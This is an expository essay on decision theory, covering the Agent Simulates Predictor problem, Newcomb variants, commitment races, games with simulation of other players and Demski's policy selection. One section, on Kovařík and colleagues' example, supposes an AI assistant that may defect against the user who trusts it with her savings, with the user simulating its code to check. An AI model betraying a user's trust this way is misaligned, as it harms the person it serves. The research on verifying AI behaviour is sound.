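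As in the version with transparent boxes, the EDT agent's choice stops being evidence about the money once the agent has looked. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents the lost evidential link as a path from the choice to the agent's decision rule, and from there to the prediction.

Looking makes no difference to a CDT agent, which takes both boxes whether or not it looks. An FDT agent whose graph connects its decision function to the prediction takes one box in both cases, so it also loses nothing by looking. Looking hurts only an agent that would change its choice as a result, and only if the predictor can foresee the change.

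Yudkowsky and Soares count the blindfold as evidence against EDT, arguing that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. An EDT agent can reply that this principle depends on the assumptions behind Good's theorem, and that its decision to look would be evidence of an empty box. This reply is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that the agent would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to avoid learning what is in a box, although neither paying nor learning can change the contents.

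The simulating agent is in a more awkward position, because nobody offers it a choice about whether to learn the forecast. To avoid learning it, the agent would have to recognise the danger before finishing the calculation.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981), who defended CDT, answered that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. On their view, the two-boxer gets less because her options were worse, and she chose correctly among them.

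In James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, a two-boxer called Rachel gives this answer, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Her friend Irene left the $1,000 behind and is rich. Rachel explains that the psychologist who made the prediction knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She admits that she would have been better off as Irene's type. But wishing she were like Irene means wishing for Irene's options, and she can do that without approving of Irene's choice.

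Rachel's answer fits the simulating agent. It could have $1,000 or nothing, and it took the $1,000. The quick agent took $1,000,000 when it could have had $1,001,000. So on the causal view, the quick agent makes a mistake, and the predictor rewards it for that mistake. With more computing power, the agent avoids the mistake and loses the reward. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this without changing her theory.

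A supporter of UDT would find it harder to give the same answer, because that answer also condemns one-boxing in the standard problem, which UDT recommends. She would have to say that Rachel's excuse is bad when the choice and the prediction are connected but good once the agent has computed the prediction.

*Two-boxing is irrational* argues that Rachel's aim of getting more than she would have got by taking one box does not make sense. It claims that such a comparison can justify an act only if it gives the agent some plainer goal. For example, a negotiator wants only to make more money than his rival would have made in his place, which he thinks is $1 million. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million by hard work or $3 million dishonestly. His aim gives him the plain goal of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal, but it gives him no reason to prefer $3 million to $2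 million.

Once a two-boxer has decided, she expects the opaque box to be empty, so her goal is simply to get more than nothing. According to the article, one-boxing would serve that goal just as well. Before she decided, she was confident that she would get a million if she took one box, and deciding to take both has given her no evidence against this.

The argument is much weaker against the simulating agent, whose evidence that the box is empty comes from running the predictor's program. This agent has good reason to believe that one-boxing will get it nothing, so only two-boxing serves its goal of getting more than that.

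Lewis's account of the disagreement, which the article quotes, leads to the same conclusion. He thought one-boxers rely on indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers rely on counterfactuals about what they would have lost by taking one box. Once the agent has computed a forecast of two-boxing, both kinds of conditional support taking both boxes, so many people who one-box in the standard problem could agree with the simulating agent's final step.

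### Is winning the right standard?

Yudkowsky rejects Rachel's answer. "Rational agents should WIN", he writes, and an agent should give up any method of reasoning that predictably loses. He denies that the predictor in Newcomb's problem favours irrational people, because it rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasoning. He concludes that nobody should claim to be more rational than someone else while envying that person only for their choice. To test the reader's attachment to two-boxing, he replaces the money with medicine for a dying daughter. The transparent box contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may contain one with a 95% chance.

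Yudkowsky's standard counts against the simulating agent's decision theory in ASP, because what the agent has reason to envy is the quick agent's choice, not its small computing budget. The patient one-boxer has a large budget and still gets the million, so the predictor is not rewarding a small budget. The simulating agent could also have had the million by reliably returning a different answer. Yudkowsky acknowledges, however, that his essay is not a knockdown criticism of CDT.

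Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the appeal to winning is less neutral than it looks, because the winner depends on which situations one compares. If two agents face the same boxes, the two-boxer always gets $1,000 more than the one-boxer. Schwarz prefers to judge theories this way, across a wide range of decision problems and regardless of how the problems came about. An engineer who wanted to build the agent with the highest lifetime payoff would instead consider how an agent's dispositions affect the problems it will face, and on that comparison one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz agrees that the engineer's comparison makes sense but doesn't think it shows which choice is rational.

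A commenter objected that if the predictor is infallible, no two-boxer ever faces a full box, so Schwarz is counting a payoff that nobody can get. Schwarz replied that the predictors in his examples are fallible. He can't give that reply for the exact model of ASP, where the predictor fills the box only after soundly proving that the agent will one-box. In that model, his comparison has to rest on the case where the box is empty.

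Schwarz's test and the engineer's also give different results on whether computing power is harmful in ASP. By the engineer's test, it costs the simulating agent $999,000. By Schwarz's, it costs nothing, because the simulating agent gets $1,000 more than the quick agent would get from the same boxes. So anyone who uses ASP to argue that a decision theory wrongly penalises intelligence has already adopted something like the engineer's test.

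FDT does not always pass that test either. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position would not have children and would have a much better life.

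Schwarz also points out that an engineer can change what an agent wants instead of how it decides. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, even if it follows CDT. The same method would work in ASP. Suppose the engineer builds an agent that would give up more than $1,000 to avoid taking the second box. This agent one-boxes after either forecast, so the predictor puts the million in the other box. The agent gets the million while keeping all its computing power and the same decision theory. Schwarz would let his own agent two-box, since he thinks problems like Newcomb's practically never arise.

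### Is ASP a fair problem?

No decision theory gets the highest payoff in every possible problem. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. These agents do best if a predictor gives money only to them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand.

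"Functional Decision Theory" acknowledges that it is hard to define a fair decision problem precisely. Suppose that someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but the FDT agent always suffers it, while other agents may escape by acting differently.

Schwarz argues that the definition also favours FDT, because it doesn't specify what "depends" means. If the outcome only has to depend on the choice evidentially, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that even the standard Newcomb problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

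Chris Leong questions whether ASP is fair in a LessWrong post, because the payoff may depend on the agent's algorithm as well as its choice. He accepts that the standard Newcomb's problem is fair.

When the predictor infers choices, a one-boxer's running time alone doesn't affect its payoff, but other features of its algorithm can. For example, an agent might take one box only if the trillionth digit of π is even. If the digit is even, but the predictor can't work this out in a million steps and leaves the opaque box empty when it reaches no conclusion, the agent takes one box and gets nothing.

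Leong is therefore right that ASP does not treat all one-boxers alike. But this doesn't excuse the simulating agent, because the predictor did work out what that agent would choose. The complaint is more serious against the predictor that leaves the box empty by default whenever an agent runs too long.

Vladimir Slepnev, who built an early exact model of ASP, agreed with Leong that the problem does not seem fair in spirit. He had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT:

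- games in which a single player moves through a tree of possible choices;
- programs that can consult an oracle about whether other programs halt;
- formulas in provability logic, the logic of statements about what can be proved.

ASP does not translate into any of the three because each leaves out ordinary programs with limited computing time, and ASP depends on one party being able to compute more than the other. Slepnev regarded finding a suitable class of ordinary programs as an open question. His result is therefore at least as much a reason to look for a better definition of fairness as a reason to dismiss ASP.

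Jessica Taylor replied that some formal definitions of fairness do include ASP. If the problem repeats and the predictor learns from earlier rounds, only the agent's policy matters, not its source code.

Wei Dai thought fairness was irrelevant. He believed some decision theory could handle ASP without doing badly elsewhere, and he saw no use in a definition that ruled the problem out. Leong suspected instead that a theory that did well on problems like ASP would do badly on others. Dai answered that if one theory does well on ASP and another does well on everything else, an agent could identify the kind of problem it faces and apply the appropriate theory. The combination would itself be a decision theory that handles both.

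This works only if the payoff depends on the act the combined theory finally recommends. A predictor that pays only genuine followers of alphabetical decision theory would pay nothing to an agent that adopted the alphabetical rule just for this problem. ASP's predictor, by contrast, will fill the box for any agent it can predict will take only that box. But the agent would have to recognise the problem and settle on one-boxing before the forecast gave it a reason to take both boxes.

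## Does predictive power cost players in other games?

The predictor in ASP has no stake in what the agent does. In ordinary games, a player who can foresee the other's move faces an opponent with money at stake, and the player who predicts better sometimes earns less there too. These games help show whether predictive power itself lowers a player's payoff.

### Writing 9 against a perfect predictor

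Soares and Fallenstein describe a game they credit to Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it predicts very well.

The human reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will predict this, and its best reply will be 1. So she writes 9, the agent writes 1, and she gets nine times as much as the agent despite having far less computing power.

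Writing 10 could earn more than writing 9, but it would be riskier because the agent would earn nothing whatever it replied. The agent would therefore have no reason to write 0, and any other number would leave both players with nothing. Nine is the highest number that still lets the agent gain from a compatible reply.

Prediction can still help the agent in this game. Two players who can't predict each other might both write 6 and get nothing, but the agent can always keep the total from exceeding $10. It gets $5 against a human who doesn't know it can predict and writes 5, and $7 against a timid one who writes 3. The agent does badly only when the human knows about its ability.

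The result also depends on how the agent uses its prediction. Suppose the human knows the agent's whole rule and picks the number that pays her best against it:

| Agent's rule | Human's best number | Human's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the number that pays most, or 10 if nothing pays | 9 | $9 | $1 |
| Write 5 whatever the human writes | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| Write 9 if the human writes 1, and 10 otherwise | 1 | $1 | $9 |

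The agent in the bottom row predicts just as well as the one in the top row and gets $9. But if the human writes 9 regardless, its rule requires it to write 10 and get nothing, when it could have had $1. The UDT agent won't do this, because once it has deduced that the human writes 9, it treats the 9 as fixed, just as the simulating agent in ASP treats the forecast as fixed.

### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

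In a smaller version of the game, players write numbers from 0 to 3, and the total may not exceed 3. Writing 0 always earns nothing, so writing 1 is never worse. If nobody writes 0, writing 3 also earns nothing. The remaining choices, 1 and 2, look like cooperation and defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

Chicken is a closer match. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The table gives one player's payoffs in all three games, where "giving way" means cooperating, writing 1 or swerving. The prisoner's dilemma figures are Soares and Fallenstein's, and the Chicken figures are illustrative.

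| Player's choice | Opponent's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Number game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way | Gives way | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gives way | Stands firm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stands firm | Gives way | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Stands firm | Stands firm | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, standing firm gives a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, but in the number game and Chicken it does so only if the opponent gives way. Against an opponent who stands firm, a player in either of those games gets 0 by standing firm and 1 by giving way. The number game differs slightly from Chicken because a player who writes 1 gets the same amount whatever the opponent writes, whereas a driver who swerves would prefer the other driver to swerve too.

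A player who always makes the best reply will defect in the prisoner's dilemma whatever it predicts, so its opponent can't influence it by being predictable. In Chicken, the best reply depends on the prediction, so the opponent can choose the move that leads to the reply he wants.

The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in his book *Superior Beings* (1983). An omniscient driver, in his sense, foresees what the other driver will do. An opponent who knows this drives straight on, confident that the omniscient driver will foresee it and swerve. With the payoffs above, the omniscient driver gets 1 and the opponent gets 3. Two drivers without foresight might each toss a fair coin to decide whether to swerve. This is an equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by changing strategy alone, and it gives each driver 1.5 on average. The omniscient driver therefore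 gets 0.5 less than a driver in this equilibrium, and the opponent gets 1.5 more.

Foresight helps in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who knows the other's move can always win. A general who knows the enemy's plan has a similar advantage. Here each side wants to hide its move, whereas a driver in Chicken who intends to go straight wants the other driver to know it.

### Intelligence or the order of moves?

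Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who hopes to get it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the contract. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

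The predictor in the number game might get only $1 because it is intelligent, or because the human has in effect moved first. To separate these explanations, suppose the human writes 9 on a blackboard in front of an ordinary person and leaves the room. The ordinary person writes 1 and gets $1 without predicting anything. If the predictor instead writes 9 on the blackboard before the human chooses, the human writes 1 and the predictor gets $9, with its predictive power unchanged. The larger payoff goes to whoever moves first, whether or not that player is the better predictor.

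Predictive power still matters, because it can let the opponent move first. Schelling's buyer needs a contract and a way to show it to the seller, while the human in the number game only has to choose 9, because the predictor will find out without being told. Schelling also noted that being out of contact can protect a bargainer, since a threat has no effect on someone it doesn't reach. A player that always simulates its opponent loses this protection.

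In Chicken, the first mover has the advantage because its course is fixed, not because it is stupid. A car with a rock on its accelerator will beat any driver who prefers swerving to crashing, because nothing the driver does will make the car swerve. A brilliant driver would do just as well if she threw her steering wheel out of the window in full view of her opponent.

In ASP the agent also moves second in the sense that matters, since it takes the forecast as given and replies to it. But the human writes 9 for the sake of the money, and ASP's predictor has no such motive. To compare the two, suppose the predictor earns one point for a correct forecast. Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the predictor's:

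| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000; 1 point | $0; 0 points |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000; 0 points | $1,000; 1 point |

Two-boxing pays the agent more whatever the predictor forecasts, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma, so no forecast gives the agent a reason to take one box. Since an agent that makes the best reply always takes two boxes, the only correct forecast is "two boxes", and the agent gets only $1,000. If the agent could move first, in full view of the predictor, it would take one box. The predictor would then fill that box and earn the same single point it earns for correctly forecasting two boxes.

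The order of moves therefore explains the loss in ASP too, but the players in ASP have no conflict of interest. In the number game, a rule that earns the agent $9 leaves the human with $1, so she has a strong reason to adopt a similar rule herself. In ASP, the predictor loses nothing when the agent reliably takes one box. A remedy that works in ASP may therefore still fail in the number game, where it must also overcome a rival who profits from the agent's mistake.

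### Programs that go "logically first"

In August 2009, some months before Drescher proposed ASP, Wei Dai raised the same worry in a discussion of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT.

Dai imagined a contest with three players. Two are AIs that follow TDT, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. The reader designs the third. The organiser shows the reader's program to the two TDT players, then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Neither knows which opponent it has. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

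Suppose the reader submits a CDT program, which always defects. A TDT player that takes part is equally likely to face the CDT program or the other TDT player, whose choice will match its own. Cooperating has an expected payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, and defecting has a payoff of 1. So the TDT players cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6 whenever it plays. If the reader submits a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and it gets 5, so the reader does better with the CDT program, which ignores logical connections.

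The TDT players keep cooperating as long as their chance *q* of meeting another TDT player is above 20% (5*q* > 1). Another participant in the discussion imagined a child born into a TDT population with a mutation that makes him follow CDT. If nobody can recognise him, he prospers by defecting against his cooperative neighbours, and the mutation should spread. With Dai's payoffs, the neighbours would have reason to keep cooperating until about four-fifths of the population carried it.

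Yudkowsky suggested that TDT players might defect whenever somebody submits a CDT program, so that nobody would have an incentive to submit one. The participant who had imagined the mutant child answered that evolution or chance might produce CDT agents, and neither responds to incentives.

Yudkowsky also compared the CDT program to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. The cardboard goes "logically first", because the other players must take its move as given. But it can't adapt to a different game, and somebody had to decide what to write on it. A designer who submits a CDT program because she expects the TDT players to cooperate has already reasoned about their response, so it is doubtful whether her choice comes first. This reply counts against a designer, but not against a defector that arose by accident.

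Only a few agents can profit from disguising themselves as simple. If clever agents do this often, others will start to suspect that a simple-looking agent is really a clever one, and may refuse to cooperate with any agent that looks simple.

Dai proposed that if one player can simulate another but not the reverse, the player that can be simulated decides first in logical order. He applied this to a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. A UDT agent that moves second can cooperate even after seeing the first player's move. But if it has enough computing power to work out that move by simulation, it defects, for the same reason that the simulating agent two-boxes in ASP. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1 when both could have had 5.

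Here the weaker player suffers as much as the stronger one, unlike in Chicken. When another participant asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection, Dai said it had no choice. UDT's "mathematical intuition" subroutine determines whether it runs the simulation, and UDT doesn't control how that subroutine works.

Yudkowsky thought a rational agent should never regret extra computing power, since it can always use less. Dai pointed out two difficulties with using less in a game. An opponent that reasons the same way may also decide to use less power, and an opponent that can't simulate the agent may not believe the agent is holding back.

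### Commitment races

If the player who commits first has the advantage, each player has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger of this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). An agent that thinks for longer may discover that its opponent has already committed, and then its best reply is to give way. To avoid this, it may commit before it has thought much. "Before" refers to the order of reasoning as well as to clock time, so an agent can lose the race by thinking further ahead than its opponent.

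Early commitments are dangerous because their makers know so little. If both players in the number game commit to 9, both get nothing.

Suppose each player must either immediately commit to writing 9 or wait. A player who waits writes 1 if the other has committed. If both wait, each writes 5. Let *r* be the probability that the opponent commits.

- Committing is worth 9 × (1 − *r*).
- Waiting is worth *r* + 5 × (1 − *r*).

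Committing is worth more whenever *r* is below 0.8, so a player who thinks the opponent has probably already committed may still do best to commit. In the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each commits with probability 0.8. Both commit 64% of the time and get nothing, and each averages $1.80, compared with the $5 each would get if both waited.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful in the 2009 discussion. He argued that if both players want to go logically first, probably neither will. He also suggested that an agent should refuse to respond to most threats but still respond to offers, such as a mutually profitable trade of silver for gold. Others would then have no incentive to threaten an agent they knew followed this policy. But an opponent might have committed to its threat without regard to the policy, and then the players are again disputing who went first. Yudkowsky acknowledged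 that his theory had no complete account of logical order.

ASP doesn't produce this kind of race, because the predictor has no demand of its own to commit to. An agent that commits to one-boxing too early risks missing some fact about its situation, but it won't face a predictor that has committed, for its own benefit, to leaving the box empty.

### When simulating the other player helps

Greater predictive power can also make both players better off. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some of their payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. They had AI agents in mind, since anyone with an agent's source code may be able to run it in advance.

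In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are Alice's and then Bobble's:

| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If there is any chance that Alice will trust the AI, Bobble earns more by having it defect. Alice expects this, so she walks out in every equilibrium, and both get nothing.

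Now suppose Bobble shares the AI's source code, and Alice can pay 7 to simulate it before deciding. The AI can't tell that it is in a simulation, or can't act on that. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble's AI defects with probability 7/100. Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and trusts it without simulating it with probability 1/6.

Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In thousands of dollars, trusting blindly is worth 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 to Alice, and simulating first is worth the same, 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, since Alice then trusts the AI whether or not she simulates first. Defecting earns 150 only when she doesn't check, which has probability 1/6, so it also averages 25. Compared with walking out, Alice is $16,250 better off on average and Bobble $25,000.

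Simulation makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it, because the old outcome can still occur. If the AI cooperates less than 28% of the time, simulating it isn't worth the fee, and Alice walks out without simulating it.

In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six at any price between 0 and 20, because at that rate Bobble gains nothing by defecting more or less often. A lower price instead makes Bobble defect less often. Bobble defects with probability *c*/100, where *c* is the price, so at a price of 1 it defects once in a hundred times.

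Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a move in advance and the simulator then made its best reply. If a technical condition about ties also holds, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

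Simulation helps here because it lets the simulated player commit. Bobble is in much the same position as an agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Bobble could take more from someone who had already trusted it, but it gains when the other side can check what it will do.

### When simulation does harm

In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation never hurts the player who can use it and never helps the other. In other games, it can hurt both. In one of the paper's examples, two people can start a business that pays each of them 100. One of them then locks up his share with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities, and a wrong guess means jail. If she can easily simulate his choice of password, she will steal his share. He foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither of them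 earns the 100.

The ability to simulate can also harm only the player who has it, even when simulating is free and voluntary. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a "commitment game". The simulator chooses Up or Down, the other player chooses Left or Right, and each cell gives the simulator's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left gives the other player a higher payoff whatever the simulator does. He therefore chooses Left and the simulator plays Down, so the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the other player expects to be simulated, he can choose Right instead. The simulator's best reply is then Up, which gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. Free simulation adds this second equilibrium, and if someone paid the simulator to simulate, only the second would remain. Declining to simulate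 at the last moment wouldn't help the simulator, because it can get at most 1 against Right.

Paying a driver in Chicken to simulate her opponent likewise leaves only the equilibrium in which she swerves. This harms her if the other driver would otherwise have swerved, but not if she would have swerved anyway. In a game where two people want to meet but prefer different places, the player who simulates may even gain, because without simulation they might have missed each other.

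To model ASP in this framework, suppose again that the predictor earns a point for accuracy, and let the agent simulate it for free. Two-boxing is the agent's best reply to either forecast, so the information is worth nothing to the agent, and its equilibrium payoff is $1,000 with or without the simulation. There is no loss in this framework because a player's choices are compared with the other player's strategy held fixed, which makes even the weak agent take both boxes. Simulation costs the agent $999,000 only if a weak agent would have one-boxed because of a logical connection between its choice and the forecast. The results of Kovařík and colleagues therefore neither reproduce nor refute Drescher's argument.

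Their model also assumes that a player who simulates always makes the best reply to what it learns, which they acknowledge limits their results. The harm in the commitment game depends on this assumption, because if the other player knew that the simulator would choose Down whatever the simulation showed, he would choose Left, and the simulator would keep its payoff of 2.

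## Can an agent keep its power by deciding early?

The simulating agent would get the million if it reliably took one box regardless of the forecast it computed. An engineer could write that rule into its program, but only for a problem the engineer had foreseen. Several decision theorists have looked for a general way for an agent to arrive at such a rule itself. In the most developed proposals, the agent chooses a policy while its reasoning is still simple enough for the predictor to follow, then uses the rest of its computing power only as the policy allows.

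Suppose an agent with a billion steps faces the million-step predictor and spends its first 50,000 steps comparing ways of responding to a forecast. At that point it knows the predictor's record but not the forecast. Based on that record, the expected payoff is $990,000 for always taking one box and $11,000 for always taking both, so the agent adopts the first policy. The predictor runs the agent for 100,000 steps, sees it adopt this policy, and works out that nothing the agent learns later will change its choice, so it fills the opaque box. The agent can later simulate the predictor and discover that the box is full, but it will still take only that box and leave the $1,000.

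The quick agent gets the same amount by stopping after 1,000 steps, but the agent that decides early still has 999,950,000 steps left for anything its policy can use.

### Why UDT does not already do this

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) also chooses a policy before taking its observations into account, so the theory may seem to include this remedy already. Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) distinguishes three versions. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses an act for the observation it has received, and a UDT 1.1 agent chooses an act for every possible observation at once. A UDT 2 agent treats policies as programs and decides how long to think about which program is best.

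UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both evaluate options using the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. But neither ignores what the agent learns by calculation, such as the forecast in ASP.

Demski concludes that thinking for longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. A "logically updateless" theory would treat the results of calculation the way UDT treats observations. One commenter explained the idea with the game of Chicken, where an agent that has proved its opponent will not swerve perhaps shouldn't treat this as fixed when it chooses its own move. The commenter added that nobody knew how to do this in general.

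An agent can't set aside every mathematical fact when it chooses a policy, because even comparing two policies takes arithmetic. It has to use some results to make that choice and let the policy specify how to respond to others.

### A short run chooses and a long run acts

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) draws this line by computing time. The algorithm uses a logical inductor, which works like a market. Traders, which are themselves programs, buy and sell mathematical statements, and the price of a statement serves as its probability. Let P*ₙ* be the market after stage *n*, the latest stage the agent has time to reach. Let *f*(*n*) be a much earlier stage, such as log *n*. The agent then proceeds as follows:

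1. It runs the inductor to stage *f*(*n*).
2. It lists some policies, each of which is a program that takes the later market P*ₙ* as input and returns an act.
3. It uses the early probabilities to estimate its payoff given that it adopts each policy, and adopts the best one. Occasionally it adopts a policy at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage *n*.
5. It feeds P*ₙ* to the adopted policy and performs the act that the policy returns.

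If *n* is 1,048,576 and *f* is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, the agent chooses its policy at stage 20. At that stage, the market may not yet trade any statements about a number as large as *n*. The agent therefore estimates how each policy would do in an unspecified problem whose early stage is 20. That description fits every problem numbered from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151, so the agent in effect chooses one policy for about a million problems. The policy can take the actual problem into account later.

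The random choices guard against a mistake like the spurious counterfactual in the problem with payoffs of 5 and 10. An agent might start out believing that the better act has the lower payoff, avoid it, and never learn otherwise. If it occasionally tries the act, its estimate of the payoff improves.

The list of policies has to grow with *n* so that the best one eventually appears on it. If it grows too fast, most of the estimates are poor, and the agent has probably overrated the policy with the highest estimate. Demski argues that traders could profit by betting against such estimates, which would correct them as long as the list grew slowly enough. He thinks a suitable rate exists but did not work it out.

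### Working through ASP

The proof-based version of ASP gives the agent more searching power and the predictor stronger axioms. With logical inductors, running longer provides both advantages, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. Demski therefore gives the predictor the same inductor as the agent but less time, so the predictor only reaches stage *g*(*n*), which is later than *f*(*n*) and earlier than *n*.

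Suppose the agent chooses its policy at stage 20, the predictor stops at stage 1,000, and the agent stops at stage 1,048,576. These numbers only illustrate the order of events, since a real inductor would know almost nothing at stage 20. At stage 20 the agent cannot tell what the market will look like at stage 1,000, but if its early beliefs are good enough, it expects the forecast to match its policy. The predictor runs long enough to reproduce the policy choice. By the time the agent can reproduce the forecast, it has already adopted its policy.

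Without the early stage, the agent would find the forecast before choosing and get $1,000, like the simulating agent.

Which policy is best depends on how the predictor turns its probability of one-boxing into money. Demski considers two rules. Under one, the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its probability. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p* and the predictor's estimate is accurate, the agent's expected payoff is

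*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = $1,000 + *p* × $999,000,

so the agent does best to one-box every time. Under the other rule, the predictor puts in the full million if its probability is at least 95%. The agent then does best to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns it almost $1,000,050 on average. The same policy would do badly against the predictor from the exact model, which fills the box only after proving that the agent will one-box. That predictor would leave the box empty, and the agent would average about $50.

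Policy selection also bears on the dispute over whether the forecast depends on the choice. The agent uses conditional probabilities throughout, as an EDT agent does. At the early stage, learning which policy it adopts would change its estimate of what is in the box, but at the late stage this would no longer happen. Demski thinks neither stage gives the one correct view of what would happen if the agent chose differently, though some stages come closer to what people want from such suppositions.

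The case for one-boxing here is a sketch of what happens as *n* grows. It doesn't prove anything about a particular decision or show how large *n* has to be before the early beliefs are good enough. The policy choice depends on beliefs formed after a short run, and Demski says in a later essay that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of such beliefs.

### Too early and too late

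The million-step predictor makes the timing easier to see. It runs the agent for 100,000 steps, then reasons about it. If the predictor reaches no conclusion, it leaves the opaque box empty.

| Agent adopts a policy after | What the agent knows by then | How the predictor learns the policy | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | Almost nothing | By running the agent | $1,000,000 or $1,000, depending on an uninformed choice |
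| 50,000 steps | The predictor's record | By running the agent | $1,000,000 |
| 300,000 steps | The predictor's record | Only by reasoning | $1,000,000 if the reasoning succeeds, $0 if it doesn't |
| 2 million steps | The forecast | By reasoning that the agent will two-box | $1,000 |

The worst payoff comes from an agent that decides a little late. After 300,000 steps, it still expects the prediction to match its policy, so it settles on one-boxing. If the predictor could not work out that the agent would one-box, the box is empty, and the agent gets nothing because it also gave up the $1,000.

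The right moment to decide also differs between predictors. If a predictor needs only 500 steps, and the agent needs 1,000 to understand its record, the agent might well know the forecast before it is ready to choose a policy. No fixed stopping point is right for both this predictor and one that takes a million steps.

In a comment on Demski's 2017 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems like ASP at the beginning and deciding what to do as soon as one turned up. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor for it to recognise such problems.

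Sometimes the agent cannot decide early enough. Demski describes a creator who builds an agent to plant flowers, inspects its code, and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but never existing would be worse. This resembles ASP, with the agent's own existence in place of the money. The agent will adopt the policy of planting if it decides before it knows that it exists. But if its initial axioms or sensory data imply that it exists, it knows the outcome of the creator's decision from the start and has no reason to plant.

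### How early is early enough?

An agent that chooses an earlier stage can influence more cases, but it has to accept a loss in some of them. Demski illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for, say, $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after it sees tails.

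The predictor can replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. An agent that uses policy selection pays as long as it adopts its policy before it can work out the digit. The easier the digit is to calculate, the earlier the agent must choose. If the "coin" were whether 12 × 12 equals 144, the agent would have to choose while it still thought the product might be some other number, and many of its other beliefs at that stage would be just as bad.

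With a slower-growing *f*, the agent also takes much longer to become sensible. If *f*(*n*) = log *n*, the agent reaches stage 20 before choosing when *n* is about a million. If *f*(*n*) = log log *n*, *n* must have more than 315,000 digits.

Demski offers no principled way to choose *f*. He calls the method a "dirty trick" that gives no insight into the problems it handles, and asks whether anything formal can be said about the best moment to choose.

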